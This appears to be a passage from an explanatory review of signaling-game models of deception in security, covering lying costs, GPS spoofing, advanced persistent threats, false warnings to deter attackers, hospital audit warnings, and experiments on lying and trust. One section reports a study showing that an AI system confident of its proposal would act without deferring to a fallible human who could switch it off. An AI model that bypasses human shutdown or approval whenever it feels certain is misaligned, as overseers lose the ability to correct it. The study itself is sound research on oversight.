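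A sender at 0.9 would already have to claim 1, the highest number on the scale, so senders above 0.9 have no higher claim to make. In equilibrium, every sender above 0.88 claims 1, and the receiver estimates 0.94. Senders below 0.88 reveal their numbers. Kartik shows that some pooling at the top remains however costly lying is. This result depends on the scale having an upper limit. In an earlier paper, Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani found that even a tiny lying cost can support full revelation if the scale has no upper limit.

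Solving the same conditions for other costs, with the bias still at 0.05, gives:

| Lying cost k | Senders who reveal their number | Receiver's average squared error, compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 19% |
| 0.05 | Those below 0.36 | 8% |
| 0.1 | Those below 0.55 | 4% |
| 0.5 | Those below 0.88 | 0.2% |
| 1 | Those below 0.93 | 0.03% |

When k is 0.05 or 0.1, the senders with the highest types all claim 1 but still divide into intervals. They can do so because Kartik's model allows many ways of making the same claim, all equally costly. For instance, a company that has inflated its earnings to the maximum can, at no extra cost, add an explanation that gives some information about the true figure.

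A small lying cost also helps to choose among the equilibria of the free-message game. In the two-interval equilibrium at a bias of 0.05, a sender whose number is 0 gets an estimate of 0.2. It wants an estimate of 0.05, so it would prefer the estimate of 0 it would get if the receiver knew the truth. Kartik reports a result with Ying Chen and Joel Sobel that equilibria in which the lowest sender has this preference cannot be the limit of certain equilibria with lying costs as those costs shrink to zero. At this bias, only the three-interval equilibrium remains.

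Credulous receivers can have an effect similar to that of a lying cost. If some receivers take claims literally, a sender who exaggerates too much pushes their estimates past the estimate it wants. Kartik's framework covers this case, though telling the truth then no longer minimizes the sender's cost. This version may suit a model of fraud, where some victims don't discount what they hear.

The correction is hard for a security modeller to apply because it depends on b/k, which nobody observes directly. A receiver who thinks the largest exaggeration is 0.05, when it is really 0.1, will overestimate most numbers by 0.05. The receiver could get some idea of the true figure from past claims it has since checked.

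### Ranges where the receiver can be deceived

Zhang and Zhu call the lower range of numbers, where the receiver learns the truth, "undeceivable", and the upper range, where it learns only an interval, "deceivable". Nearly every claim in the undeceivable range is literally a lie, so the labels describe the receiver's beliefs and not the sender's honesty.

In the paper's example, with a bias of 1/8 and a lying cost of 0.1, the available claims run out at about 0.31. This is only an upper limit on the undeceivable range. Under the paper's condition that the sender on the border be indifferent, the range ends near 0.27, because senders just above that point already prefer to join the group at the top.

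Zhang and colleagues present the same model and let the receiver investigate when a message reveals only an interval containing the number. The receiver splits the interval in two and runs a test that indicates, with some errors, which part contains the number. In Zhang and Zhu's numerical example, the bias is again 1/8 and the penalty for lying is so small that every sender claims 1, but the message's wording still reveals whether the number is below or above 1/4. A test that is right 90% of the time cuts the receiver's expected loss from 0.04 to 0.02.

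This gain seems too large, because the calculation leaves the border where it was before the receiver had a test. Zhang and Zhu make the sender on the border indifferent between the average estimates for the two intervals, but that sender knows which half of each interval it would be in. Its expected loss is 0.041 if it sends the lower message and 0.023 if it sends the higher one, so it would send the higher one. If lying carried no penalty, the border would have to fall to 1/6 to make the sender there indifferent. The upper interval would then be wider, and the receiver's loss would be about 0.027.

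Zhang and Zhu suggest GPS spoofing as an application. The sender is an attacker who transmits false navigation signals to a drone, and the drone must decide what position to believe. Latitude and longitude are separate numbers, each limited to the drone's operating area. If the attacker wants the drone to think it is further north than it is, the drone can correct the false latitude in the southern part of the area. Near the northern edge, the false positions bunch together, and the drone cannot tell where it is within that range.

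An earlier model of GPS spoofing, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, has the opposite pattern, with low types pooling and high types separating. The lying-cost model would also produce this pattern if the attacker wanted the estimate to be too low, because types near the bottom of the range would run out of lower claims to make. A drone's designer therefore has to know which way an attacker would want to push it, and roughly how far, before the drone can correct what it receives.

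### Repeated contact with the same sender

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, cite a report that US companies took an average of 197 days to detect a data breach in 2018. Advanced persistent threats are attackers who use that time to move step by step towards a chosen target while posing as legitimate users. A model with only one exchange leaves out their most important decision, which is whether to take a gain now or stay hidden for a larger one later.

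In Huang and Zhu's 2018 multi-stage game, the user and the defender both act at every stage, and each sees the other's action only after the stage ends. An action at one stage therefore serves as a message for the next. Beliefs are updated by Bayes' rule, and the posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next.

Suppose that 30% of users are malicious, and that malicious users request extra privileges at 60% of stages and legitimate users at 30%. Each request doubles the odds that a user is malicious, so three requests in a row raise the probability from 30% to 46%, then 63%, then 77%. A stage without a request multiplies the odds by 4/7. An attacker who made requests at only 30% of stages would keep the defender's belief at 30% on average, so the defender would learn nothing over time, but the attacker would also have fewer chances to gain privileges.

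That assumes the defender expects such restraint. A defender who still expected attackers to make requests at 60% of stages would take each stage without a request as a sign of innocence and trust the attacker more and more.

In Huang and Zhu's game, information is incomplete on both sides because the defender also hides whether it is well trained and equipped (sophisticated) or not (primitive). Suppose that both kinds restrict half of all requests. An attacker gains 4 when a defender permits a request, and loses 2 when a primitive defender restricts it or 10 when a sophisticated one does. On average, the attacker gains 1 per request against a primitive defender and loses 3 against a sophisticated one. If the attacker can't tell them apart, it stops making requests once more than a quarter of defenders are sophisticated, which protects the primitive ones too. This protection lasts only as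 long as both kinds behave alike. If sophisticated defenders restrict requests more often, the attacker can learn about the defender from each restriction, so the attacker needs a belief that it updates from stage to stage, just as the defender does.

This realism makes an equilibrium harder to calculate, because beliefs depend on strategies at earlier stages, while the best strategy depends on payoffs at later ones. Huang and Zhu start with a guess at the beliefs, solve for strategies from the last stage back to the first, recalculate the beliefs from the first stage forward, and repeat until nothing changes. A game with finitely many stages, types and actions always has an equilibrium if beliefs can depend on the full history, so their claim that no equilibrium exists when this process fails to settle is too strong, and the procedure may be at fault.

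Full histories soon become too numerous to manage, since ten stages with two actions for each player produce about a million. Huang and Zhu's 2019 version therefore lets beliefs depend only on the current state of the system, such as the user's current privileges. This discards some of the evidence about how the user got there. When the version does track full histories, it resets the belief to the original prior after any action that should have been impossible. This rule is risky because a user whom the defender is 95% sure is malicious could return the defender's belief to the prior by taking such an action.

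### The chemical-plant case study

Huang and Zhu apply the game to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use as a benchmark. Their 2018 version has three stages:

1. The user emails an ordinary employee, the chief executive or a fake profile that the defender has planted. The defender can protect the employee's computer or the chief executive's, but not both.
2. The user may request higher privileges, and the defender permits or restricts the request.
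3. The user may access the plant's sensors, and the defender decides whether to pay for monitoring. The user's privileges determine which sensors it can tamper with, and false readings can spoil the product or shut down the plant.

An attacker who emails the fake profile gets a small, illusory reward and ends up in a honeypot, whatever it does afterwards. Legitimate users have no reason to write to someone who doesn't exist, so the trap does not harm them, whereas protecting a real computer blocks some legitimate email.

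Zhang and colleagues report simulations of a version in which only the user has a hidden type, its threat level. When the defender thinks the user is dangerous, it protects the plant with high probability and no attacker attacks. As the defender grows more trusting, it protects the plant less, and attackers with lower threat levels begin to attack. (Zhang and colleagues write in one place in the chapter that a large value of the parameter α indicates a harmless user, but the results make sense only if a large α indicates a dangerous one.) *Adaptive Strategic Cyber Defense for Advanced Persistent Threats in Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2018) likewise concludes from its experiments on the plant that a strategic defence deters attackers and improves security.

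The 2019 study, in which both sides have hidden types, concludes that defending only at the final stage is usually too late against a well-prepared attacker. It also concludes that a defender who learns from earlier stages makes attackers more cautious and reduces losses, and that deception by the defender lowers the chance of a successful attack, though it can inconvenience legitimate users.

The lesson about timing follows fairly directly from the structure of the game, since the earlier stages determine how many sensors the attacker can reach. It should carry over to other systems in which access accumulates. The size of any benefit is less certain to carry over, because it depends on payoffs for one simulated plant and on the assumption that the defender knows how each type of attacker behaves.

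### One sender and many receivers

Malware that looks for poorly protected devices sends the same message to a large and unknown number of receivers. *Proactive Defense Against Physical Denial of Service Attacks using Poisson Signaling Games* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) models this number as a random draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts of independent events. In the paper's example, an attacker takes over heating and cooling controllers to overload the power grid.

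The Poisson distribution is convenient because it makes the number of receivers of each kind, and the number that take each action, independent Poisson counts too. If the attacker's payoff is proportional to those counts, only their averages matter, so the expected number of devices scales the payoff without affecting the attacker's strategy. The expected number would affect the strategy if, for example, the grid failed only after the attacker had captured a certain number of devices, but Pawlick and Zhu solve only the proportional case.

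The message is whether to keep trying to log in after five failed attempts. Weak devices can't recognise a suspicious attempt. Strong devices can, and may lock the user out. Active devices can also report the user or take other action against it. Depending on the payoffs, there are four kinds of equilibrium:

| Equilibrium | What devices do about suspicious attempts | Does the attacker persist? |
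|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Lock out | Always |
| Resistant attacker | Active devices report | Always |
| Vulnerable attacker | Sometimes lock out | Sometimes |
| Active deterrence | Active devices sometimes report | Sometimes |

Pawlick and Zhu use these equilibria to compare two policies. One is a law requiring better security, which turns weak devices into strong ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 login sources are legitimate and 200 are malicious, and a strong device flags 10% of legitimate users and 80% of persistent attackers as suspicious. The device gains 1 by admitting a legitimate user and loses 1 by admitting an attacker. The attacker gains 1 from each device that admits it and loses 0.5 from each lockout.

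If 30% of devices are weak, the attacker always persists, because 44% of devices admit it even when strong devices lock out every suspicious user. If the law cuts the weak share to 10%, locking out every suspicious user would make persistence unprofitable. The attacker then persists half the time. At that rate, 80 attackers and 80 legitimate users look suspicious, so strong devices do equally well whether they lock suspicious users out or admit them, and they lock out 93%. Eliminating the last weak devices makes no difference to the attacker, which still persists half the time, because strong devices then lock out only 83% of suspicious users. This is why Pawlick and Zhu find that mandatory security has a limited effect.

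(Their printed formula gives 56% here instead of 50%, because it counts attackers who give up as if they were legitimate users who persisted.)

The other policy is to reward active devices for reporting attackers. Suppose that 30% of devices are weak and the rest are active, that a device loses 1 by reporting a legitimate user, and that a report hurts the attacker enough to deter it. If the reward for reporting an attacker is 1, the attacker persists half the time. A reward of 4 reduces this to 20%, and a reward of 9 to 10%. Pawlick and Zhu conclude that a large enough reward can reduce attacks to any level.

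That conclusion holds only if the active devices are numerous enough to deter the attacker without help. In the equilibrium, strong devices lock out every suspicious user, but when attackers persist only 10% of the time, 80 of the 96 suspicious users are legitimate, and a strong device would do better to admit suspicious users.

### When the sender can act again

In all the single-exchange games discussed so far, the receiver moves last. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the sender acts again after certain actions by the receiver. For example, the sender could be a defender who can disconnect a machine after an attack begins.

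Letting the sender respond to the receiver's action changes two of the conditions for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The receiver still chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, but must now predict how each type of sender would respond to each action. The sender must choose the combination of message and later response that is best for its type, given the receiver's strategy. The receiver still uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after the message.

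Benavoli and colleagues apply the sender's condition only to its response to the action that the receiver actually takes. The sender could then deter the receiver from some other action by threatening a response that would hurt both of them. A modeller can exclude such threats by requiring the sender's response to be optimal after every action that gives the sender another move.

In this application, the sender is a human who knows their preferences, and the receiver is an AI system that tries to satisfy those preferences. The system learns from the human's choices, which serve as the message. It can then carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either allows the proposal or switches the system off.

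Suppose the system assigns a 60% chance to a proposal being worth 3 to the human and a 40% chance to it being worth −2, while doing nothing is worth 0. Carrying it out is worth 1 on average. Deferring is worth 1.8 if the human always decides correctly, 1.54 if the human is wrong 10% of the time, and 0.76 if the human is wrong 40% of the time, in which case the system would go ahead without asking. A system that was certain the proposal was worth 3 would never defer to a human who made any mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is fallible, the system will defer only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

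They also find that the human has no reason to lie to the system about their preferences, because the system gains only what the human gains. This result would not carry over to a sender and receiver whose interests conflict.

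## Using warnings that may be false to deter an attacker

A defender with too few guards can put up warnings at more targets than it protects, like a householder who displays an alarm sign without buying the alarm. In the honeypot game, free messages had no effect on attacks because the attacker knew the defender would send whichever message suited it. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) shows that such messages can deter attacks if the defender commits in advance to a rule for sending them.

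### A worked example

Suppose a defender has 300 targets and picks 100 at random to guard. An attacker chooses a target, then either attacks it or withdraws. If the target is attacked while unguarded, the attacker gains 5 and the defender loses 10. If it is attacked while guarded, the attacker loses 5 and the defender gains 2. If the attacker withdraws, both get 0.

Without warnings, the attacker gains 5 × 2/3 − 5 × 1/3 = 1.67 on average, so it always attacks. Suppose the defender announces "guarded" at all 100 guarded targets and at 100 of the 200 unguarded ones. An attacker that sees the warning has an even chance of gaining or losing 5, so it does no worse by withdrawing. It then attacks only at the third of targets with no warning.

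| Where the defender warns | Targets the attacker would attack | Attacker's average payoff | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | All 300 | 1.67 | −6.00 |
| Guarded targets only | 200 unguarded | 3.33 | −6.67 |
| Guarded targets and half the unguarded ones | 100 unguarded | 1.67 | −3.33 |
| Everywhere | All 300 | 1.67 | −6.00 |

If all warnings are honest, the defender does worse than with no warnings, because the attacker can tell which targets are safe to attack. False warnings help the defender in the same way that mislabelled products helped the committed seller.

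The largest share of unguarded targets that can carry a false warning is

(attacker's loss if caught × share guarded) ÷ (attacker's gain × share unguarded)

The defender can put false warnings on at most (5 × 1/3) ÷ (5 × 2/3), or 50%, of the unguarded targets and still deter the attacker. If the attacker's gain doubled to 10, this limit would fall to 25%.

At the maximum, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and withdrawing after a warning, and the theory assumes that it withdraws. Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that a tiny change in the rule would break the tie. With 90 false warnings instead of 100, the attacker loses 0.26 on average by attacking after a warning, and the defender's payoff falls only from −3.33 to −3.67. This margin is enough to deter a perfectly rational attacker, but the experiments described below suggest that real attackers may need a larger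 one.

### Why the defender has to commit

The rule requires the defender to act against its immediate interest at two thirds of its targets. It must stay silent at 100 unguarded targets, where a warning would prevent a loss of 10, and warn at the 100 guarded targets, where silence would draw an attacker it could catch.

If warnings worked, a defender free to choose where to warn would do so at every unguarded target. Then 200 unguarded targets and at most 100 guarded ones would have warnings, so the attacker would ignore the warnings and attack.

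Xu and colleagues argue that the defender has a reason to keep to its rule, since attackers would otherwise stop trusting the warnings. This holds only if attackers can find out how often the warnings are false. One false warning doesn't show that the defender has broken the rule, because the rule allows some. Half of all warnings are true under the rule, compared with a third if the defender always warns. To tell the two apart, an attacker would have to ignore about 36 warnings and record the results, and even that would be a rough test. The defender therefore has more reason to keep to the rule when it faces many attackers who share their results than when it faces a single intruder.

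Some models of deterrence do not require commitment. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, study a defender that can signal its ability to retaliate but cannot be sure who attacked it. Noisy signals deter attacks in some of the model's equilibria, but in another the defender gains because its signals lead to more attacks.

### Two-stage security games

The model by Xu and colleagues extends the Stackelberg security game, which researchers have used to schedule air marshals and airport checkpoints. In the basic game, the defender assigns guards at random, and the attacker learns by watching how often each target is guarded, but not where the guards are on a given day. Xu and colleagues add a second stage, in which the attacker approaches a target, receives a message from the defender about it and decides whether to go on. Unlike the sender in the earlier signaling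 games, the defender chooses the prior as well as the message, because it decides how often to guard each target.

In their example, scaled here to 20 flights and nine air marshals, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 2 if the attacked flight has no marshal. If it has one, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. Each flight has a marshal 45% of the time, so the attacker expects to gain 0.1 and attacks, and the defender's expected payoff is −0.65. A tenth marshal would prevent the attack. The defender can do almost as well by having the captain announce a marshal on every flight that has one and on about 82% of those that don't. The attacker then attacks only on the 10% of flights without an announcement, which raises the defender's expected payoff to −0.20.

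The attacker still gets 0.1, and Xu and colleagues prove that the best rule always leaves the attacker's payoff unchanged. The defender gains by preventing attacks that are bad for the two sides combined. In the first example, an attack after a warning is worth 0 to the attacker and −4 to the defender, so preventing it helps the defender without hurting the attacker. As with other committed senders, messages don't help the defender if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

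The method can also attract attackers. Suppose 180 of the 300 targets have guards, enough to keep the attacker away, and the defender now gains 10 from a catch and loses 2 from a successful attack. The defender can leave out the warning at all 120 unguarded targets and at 120 of the guarded ones. The attacker is then willing to attack wherever there is no warning, and the defender averages 3.2 per target instead of 0. This suits a defender with honeypots, who cares more about catching intruders than about what they access.

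Xu and colleagues also ran more than 20,000 simulated games with random payoffs. The defender did better with the two-stage method than in the basic game, especially where the defender's payoff would otherwise have been negative. Xu, Freeman and colleagues extended the approach to players with private information about their payoffs. In that case, each type of attacker must be willing to follow the message meant for it.

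The attacker gets a message about only one target, which is an important restriction. In the first example, an attacker who could look at several targets before choosing would need only three looks on average to find one without a warning, and that target would certainly be unguarded. Xu and colleagues leave this case as an open question. It may be the more realistic case for a computer network, where an intruder can often probe many machines with little effort.

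### Missed intruders and missed warnings

*To Signal or Not To Signal* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to drones that search for poachers in South African parks at night. A drone cannot stop a poacher, but it can notify rangers and flash its lights to suggest that rangers are close. However, its thermal camera may miss the poacher, and trees may hide the lights from him.

Missed warnings can do considerable harm. If the attacker in the first example fails to notice 30% of warnings, it attacks 160 targets instead of 100. It runs into guards at 30 of them, but the defender's average payoff still falls from −3.33 to −4.13.

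Bondi and colleagues let the rangers move after the drones have reported, and let a drone flash its lights even when it has detected nobody. If it flashed only after a detection, a poacher who saw no lights would have good reason to think it had missed him. Allowing flashes without a detection works better, because the poacher then cannot tell from the lights whether the drone has seen him or whether a ranger is coming. The rangers also check important sites where the drones have reported nothing.

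In simulations with ten sites, three drones and one patroller, Bondi and colleagues raised the share of poachers that the drones miss from 0% to 90%. The defender's payoff, on a normalized scale, fell by 12% if its strategy allowed for the misses and by 210% if it did not. A defender who ignored the misses left many sites with a drone but no ranger on the way, and poachers chose those sites. Unseen lights reduced the payoff less, by 1% if the strategy allowed for them and by 18% if it did not.

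In their simulation of a real park, with a 30% miss rate, a defender who assumed that the drones never missed did worse than one with no drones. In separate simulations, adding drones was better than adding a patroller at a 30% miss rate, but worse at 80%. These results leave out false detections, on the grounds that people can check the video, and no poachers took part.

Finding the best strategy is also computationally hard. The method by Bondi and colleagues handled networks of up to 80 sites, but within an hour it solved only 13 of 40 networks with 90 or 100 sites. *Evolutionary Approach to Security Games with Signaling* (2022) applies an evolutionary algorithm to the same kind of game.

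### Warnings in audit games

Hospitals give staff broad access to patient records because delays could harm patients, and audit some of the accesses afterwards. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu et al., 2019) models a system that flags suspicious accesses, such as an employee opening the record of someone with the same surname. The system can warn the user that the access may be investigated and ask whether they want to proceed. At the end of each day, an auditor checks as many flagged accesses as the budget allows.

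The auditor sends the warning before choosing what to check, so the warning can't reveal a hidden fact. Instead, the auditor commits to checking a larger share of the accesses that triggered a warning. The auditor warns only that an investigation is possible, so the message isn't a lie in Sobel's sense.

In Yan and colleagues' payoffs for the surname case, an employee who snoops gains 400 if nobody checks the access and loses 2,000 if someone does. The hospital loses 400 in the first case and gains 100 in the second. Suppose the auditor can check 10% of these accesses. Without warnings, the snooper expects to gain 160 and goes ahead, and the hospital loses 350 on average. The hospital could instead warn 60% of the users, check one sixth of those accesses and check none of the others. A snooper who sees the warning expects to gain nothing by continuing, and quits. The hospital's expected loss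 falls to 160.

Warnings also drive away honest staff. In three months of records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which already used warnings, 18.6% of users who saw one gave up. The system flags about 197 accesses a day for a shared surname, so the rule above would produce about 118 warnings and drive away about 22 people. If each departure counts as a loss of 1, warnings are well worth using, because they save 190 and lose 22. If each counts as a loss of more than about 8.7, the hospital should not warn anyone. Yan and colleagues prove that warnings should stop once this loss is high enough.

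That comparison assumes one attack every day. So does the formula that Yan and colleagues optimize, although they describe attacks as extremely rare. If somebody snooped on only one day in ten, the warnings would save an average of 19 a day but cost 22, even at the lowest cost per departure. A hospital would need to put a realistic attack rate into the model before using it to decide whether to warn.

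Because the auditor never checks an access without a warning, a snooper could quit at each warning and try again until none appeared. Yan and colleagues therefore reserve part of the budget for checking people who quit and return. Honest users who come back later would also use up some of that reserve.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on 10.75 million accesses by Vanderbilt staff over 56 working days in 2017, of which the system flagged about 460 a day. On 15 test days, they compared the best warning rule with the same kind of real-time auditing without warnings. The hospital's expected payoff improved by these amounts:

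| Audits a day | Each departure costs 1, with 1% of the budget in reserve | Each departure costs 10, with 5% in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 31% |
| 70 | 77% | 62% |

Warnings help most when the auditor can already check a fair share of the flagged accesses, because each audit makes several warnings credible. The test used real accesses but a hypothetical, perfectly rational snooper, so the gains are calculated rather than observed reductions in snooping.

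### How people respond to the warnings

In the Insider Attack Game, volunteers play an employee who steals data from company computers. Two security analysts each watch one of six computers. Players see each computer's reward, penalty and chance of being monitored. They choose a computer, read a message about whether an analyst is watching it, and then attack or withdraw. After five practice trials, they play four rounds of 25 trials.

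The computer sets the false-warning rate for each target using the formula above. For example, one target has a reward of 9 and a penalty of 9 if an analyst is watching. An analyst watches it 42% of the time, so the computer shows a false warning on 72% of the other occasions. On average, a third of trials have a true warning, a third have a false one, and a third have none, as in the first example.

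A perfectly rational attacker who withdrew after every warning would attack on 33% of trials. *Adaptive Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) reports that 100 players attacked on almost 80% of trials, and more than 70% of the time after a warning. Some players mostly obeyed the warnings, but a large group attacked on at least 95% of trials.

Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, found that warnings that were sometimes false reduced attacks compared with no warnings, though by less than the theory predicted. According to a later paper by the same group, these warnings also protected the computers better than purely truthful ones did.

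Cranford and colleagues attribute the high attack rate to how people learn. In their cognitive model, a player judges an attack by remembering similar ones, and recent and frequent experiences count for more. Players also remember what they expected to happen, so an optimistic player can stay optimistic after a loss. A player who has ignored one warning and found it false is more likely to ignore the next. The model reproduced both the average attack rate and the differences between players.

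Players who ignored warnings gave up no expected points, because the rule makes attacking after a warning worth exactly zero on average, the same as withdrawing. The result therefore contradicts the assumption that people withdraw when they are indifferent, but it is less damaging to the theory of rational choice than it looks. A fairer test of the players' rationality would make attacks after a warning clearly unprofitable.

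Sending fewer false warnings would make attacking after a warning worse for the attacker, but it would also expose more targets. In the first example, if attackers ignore 70% of warnings, the defender gets −5.20. Cutting false warnings from 100 to 50 would make an attack after a warning lose 1.67 on average, but it would also leave 150 unguarded targets without a warning. The defender would do better than −5.20 only if attackers then ignored fewer than 20% of warnings. *Warning Time* (Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues, 2019) studies how to warn attackers who are not perfectly rational, and *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone* (Cooney, Wang and colleagues) looks for ways to send warnings that more attackers will obey.

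Cranford and colleagues instead adapted the warnings to each player. Their 2020 method uses a player's history to estimate how likely that player is to attack after a warning. It then chooses between a block of trials with some false warnings and a block with only true ones. In the block with only true warnings, players who ignore them keep losing and may start to believe them again. In an experiment, players obeyed the adapted warnings more often than the fixed ones, but they still attacked more than the cognitive model had predicted, and deterrence remained far below the level the theory predicts.

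How long a defender needs to tell the truth depends on how quickly the attacker's trust returns. In *Co-ADAM*, a model of decoys in industrial networks, an attacker becomes more sceptical after heavy exposure to deception, and this scepticism fades by 8% a step when deception is rare. At its peak, scepticism reduces the attacker's chance of falling for a decoy by 64%, and it halves after about eight steps with little deception. A defender would need to measure the equivalent rates for warnings before using them to plan truthful periods.

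Confusing the attacker may also deter attacks. In *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) imitated attackers who misread signals by suppressing 30% of the scheduled warnings and adding a warning in 10% of the cases that should have had none. They adjusted the false-warning rate to keep the attacker indifferent, which in the first example would mean lowering it from 50% to 42%. The 101 players attacked less often than those in the 2021 study, and many attacked on about 60% of trials.

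The reduction came mainly after warnings, although the unexpected losses had occurred when no warning appeared. Cranford and colleagues suggest that players who lost points without seeing a warning remembered the event as if there had been one. They added this explanation to their model after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told players that a "not monitored" message was always true, which was incorrect in this version.

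The comparison group was an earlier set of players, so people were not randomly assigned to the original warnings. The defender's losses differed mainly in the first two rounds and were about the same in the last two, so the effect may wear off with experience. The players were online workers earning one cent a point, and Cranford and colleagues acknowledge that professional attackers might cope better with the uncertainty.

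## Comparing the predictions with what people do

In the Insider Attack Game, players attacked more than twice as often as the theory predicts. Signaling games make several other predictions that experiments can test:

1. Senders mix honest messages and lies in definite proportions, which depend on the payoffs and on any detector.
2. Receivers discount each message by Bayes' rule, allowing for how often each type of sender would send it.
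3. Receivers act on an alert only when the prior is not extreme. If one type of sender is much more common than the other, an alert should not change what they do.

### Reluctance to lie

In a cheap-talk game, a sender who expects the receiver to believe a profitable lie should always tell it. Uri Gneezy tested this prediction in a 2005 experiment that Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) reanalyse in *Deception*. Only the sender knew how much options A and B would pay each player. The sender told the receiver either that A would earn the receiver more or that B would, and the receiver then chose an option. In all three versions of the game, A paid the receiver more and B paid the sender more.

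Receivers followed the message about 80% of the time, and senders expected this. A lie therefore raised the sender's expected payoff by 60% of the difference between the options. Gneezy also had other people choose between the options directly, with an 80% chance that their choice would take effect, so that the stakes were the same but nobody had to lie:

| Sender's expected gain from B | Receiver's expected loss from B | Senders who lied to get B | People who chose B directly |
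|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $0.60 | 36% | 66% |
| $0.60 | $6 | 17% | 42% |
| $6 | $6 | 52% | 91% |

If people had no aversion to lying, the last two columns would match. The gaps of 25 to 39 percentage points suggest that many people who would take the money would not lie for it. A fixed aversion to lying cannot explain the whole pattern, because senders had the same amount to gain in the first two versions but lied half as often when the receiver had more to lose.

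Battigalli and colleagues attribute the results to guilt. In their model, a sender feels guilty about leaving the receiver with less than the receiver expected. Losing $10 disappoints the receiver more than losing $1, but less than ten times as much, because the receiver may never have expected as much as $15. Compared with the first version, a sender who lies in the second gains the same amount but feels more guilt, and one who lies in the third gains ten times as much but feels less than ten times the guilt. The model therefore predicts the most lying in the third version and the least in the second, which matches the order of the observed rates.

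The theory also allows for people who lie without remorse. Some poker players lie about hands they did not have to show, but their opponents expect it, so nobody is disappointed. If this is right, a defender who misdescribes machines to an intruder should feel little reluctance, and the assumption that lying carries no penalty suits network security better than conversations between people who expect honesty.

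Gneezy's experiment tests that assumption directly. It is a much weaker test of Bayesian updating, because the receivers did not know the possible payoffs or even whether the sender's interests conflicted with theirs, so almost any level of trust was reasonable.

Senders in *Deceptive Communication* preferred evasion to direct lies, which also seems to reflect a reluctance to lie. In its three experiments, with 3,615 participants, each sender could either tell the truth or use one kind of deception: a direct lie, a partial truth, a claim of ignorance or silence. Senders did not expect evasions to work better than direct lies, and their preference for evasion weakened when they knew the receiver would later learn what they had done. A detector that reacts only to false statements would miss partial truths and silence, which some people feel less guilty about using.

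### Receivers who believe too much

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, ran a game in which both sides knew the prior and the payoffs, so Bayes' rule gives a clear prediction. The 540 participants each played 30 rounds, each time with a new random partner. The sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told the receiver their values. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, and the sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted.

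In one version of the game, a hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11, which made 44% of possible hands good. In another, the cutoff was 9, which made 65% good. If receivers can't check the message, the theory predicts that they will reject every hand in the first version and accept every hand in the second. In practice, they accepted 44% of hands in the first and 71% in the second.

Senders were slightly more honest than was in their interest. With the cutoff at 11, they reported 12% of bad hands truthfully. If they passed off all the other bad hands as good, a claim to have a good hand was true about 47% of the time, so a receiver who considered only that claim should still have rejected it. Receivers made the right decision 52% of the time, less often than if they had ignored the messages and always rejected. The best possible response to the messages would have been right 63%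 of the time, so the extra honesty could have helped receivers, but they trusted the wrong claims.

Receivers in *Deceptive Communication* thought senders were equally likely to deceive with each kind of message, but they were most likely to do what the sender wanted after a direct lie. The paper concludes that receivers take messages at face value and follow whichever message points most clearly to an action.

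### Messages that receivers can partly check

Burdea and colleagues also ran games in which the receiver saw one of the two cards. In some sessions the receiver chose the card after hearing the sender's claim, and in others the sender chose it. Receivers made the right decision much more often in both:

| Cutoff for a good hand | Evidence | Right if receivers ignored everything | Actually right | Right in the receiver's best equilibrium | Right with the best response to actual senders |
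|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | None | 56% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| 11 | Receiver picks a card | 56% | 78% | 81% | 85% |
| 11 | Sender picks a card | 56% | 77% | 81% | 83% |
| 9 | None | 66% | 64% | 66% | 72% |
| 9 | Receiver picks a card | 66% | 87% | 89% | 88% |
| 9 | Sender picks a card | 66% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

Hard evidence did not make senders much more honest. With the cutoff at 11, they reported about 20% of bad hands truthfully, compared with 12% when the receiver could see neither card, a difference that was not statistically significant. But evidence did change how they lied. When the receiver could pick a card, senders inflated 42% of bad hands to exactly 11, up from 22% with no evidence. A sender whose best card was a 6, for instance, could safely claim little more than a 6 and a 5.

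When receivers picked the card, they found a false claim in 30% of the hands that senders described as good. They rejected 95% of the hands with an exposed lie, which was sensible because only about a tenth of those hands were good. Receivers were too lenient when the card matched the claim but had a low value, although this mistake lowered their payoffs only slightly.

Whether the sender or the receiver picked the card made no significant difference to receivers. When senders picked, they nearly always showed their higher card. When receivers picked, they checked the higher claim only about two thirds of the time, as if running random audits. They were more likely to expose a lie this way, but they saw the sender's higher card less often.

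This experiment tests whether people can combine a doubtful message with reliable evidence. But a card never gives a false alert, so the results don't show how people would weigh an alert that is often wrong.

### Senders who can bind themselves

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, put people in almost the same position as the seller who labels half of the bad products "good". An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour of the ball drawn, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red. With full commitment, the sender should say "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue.

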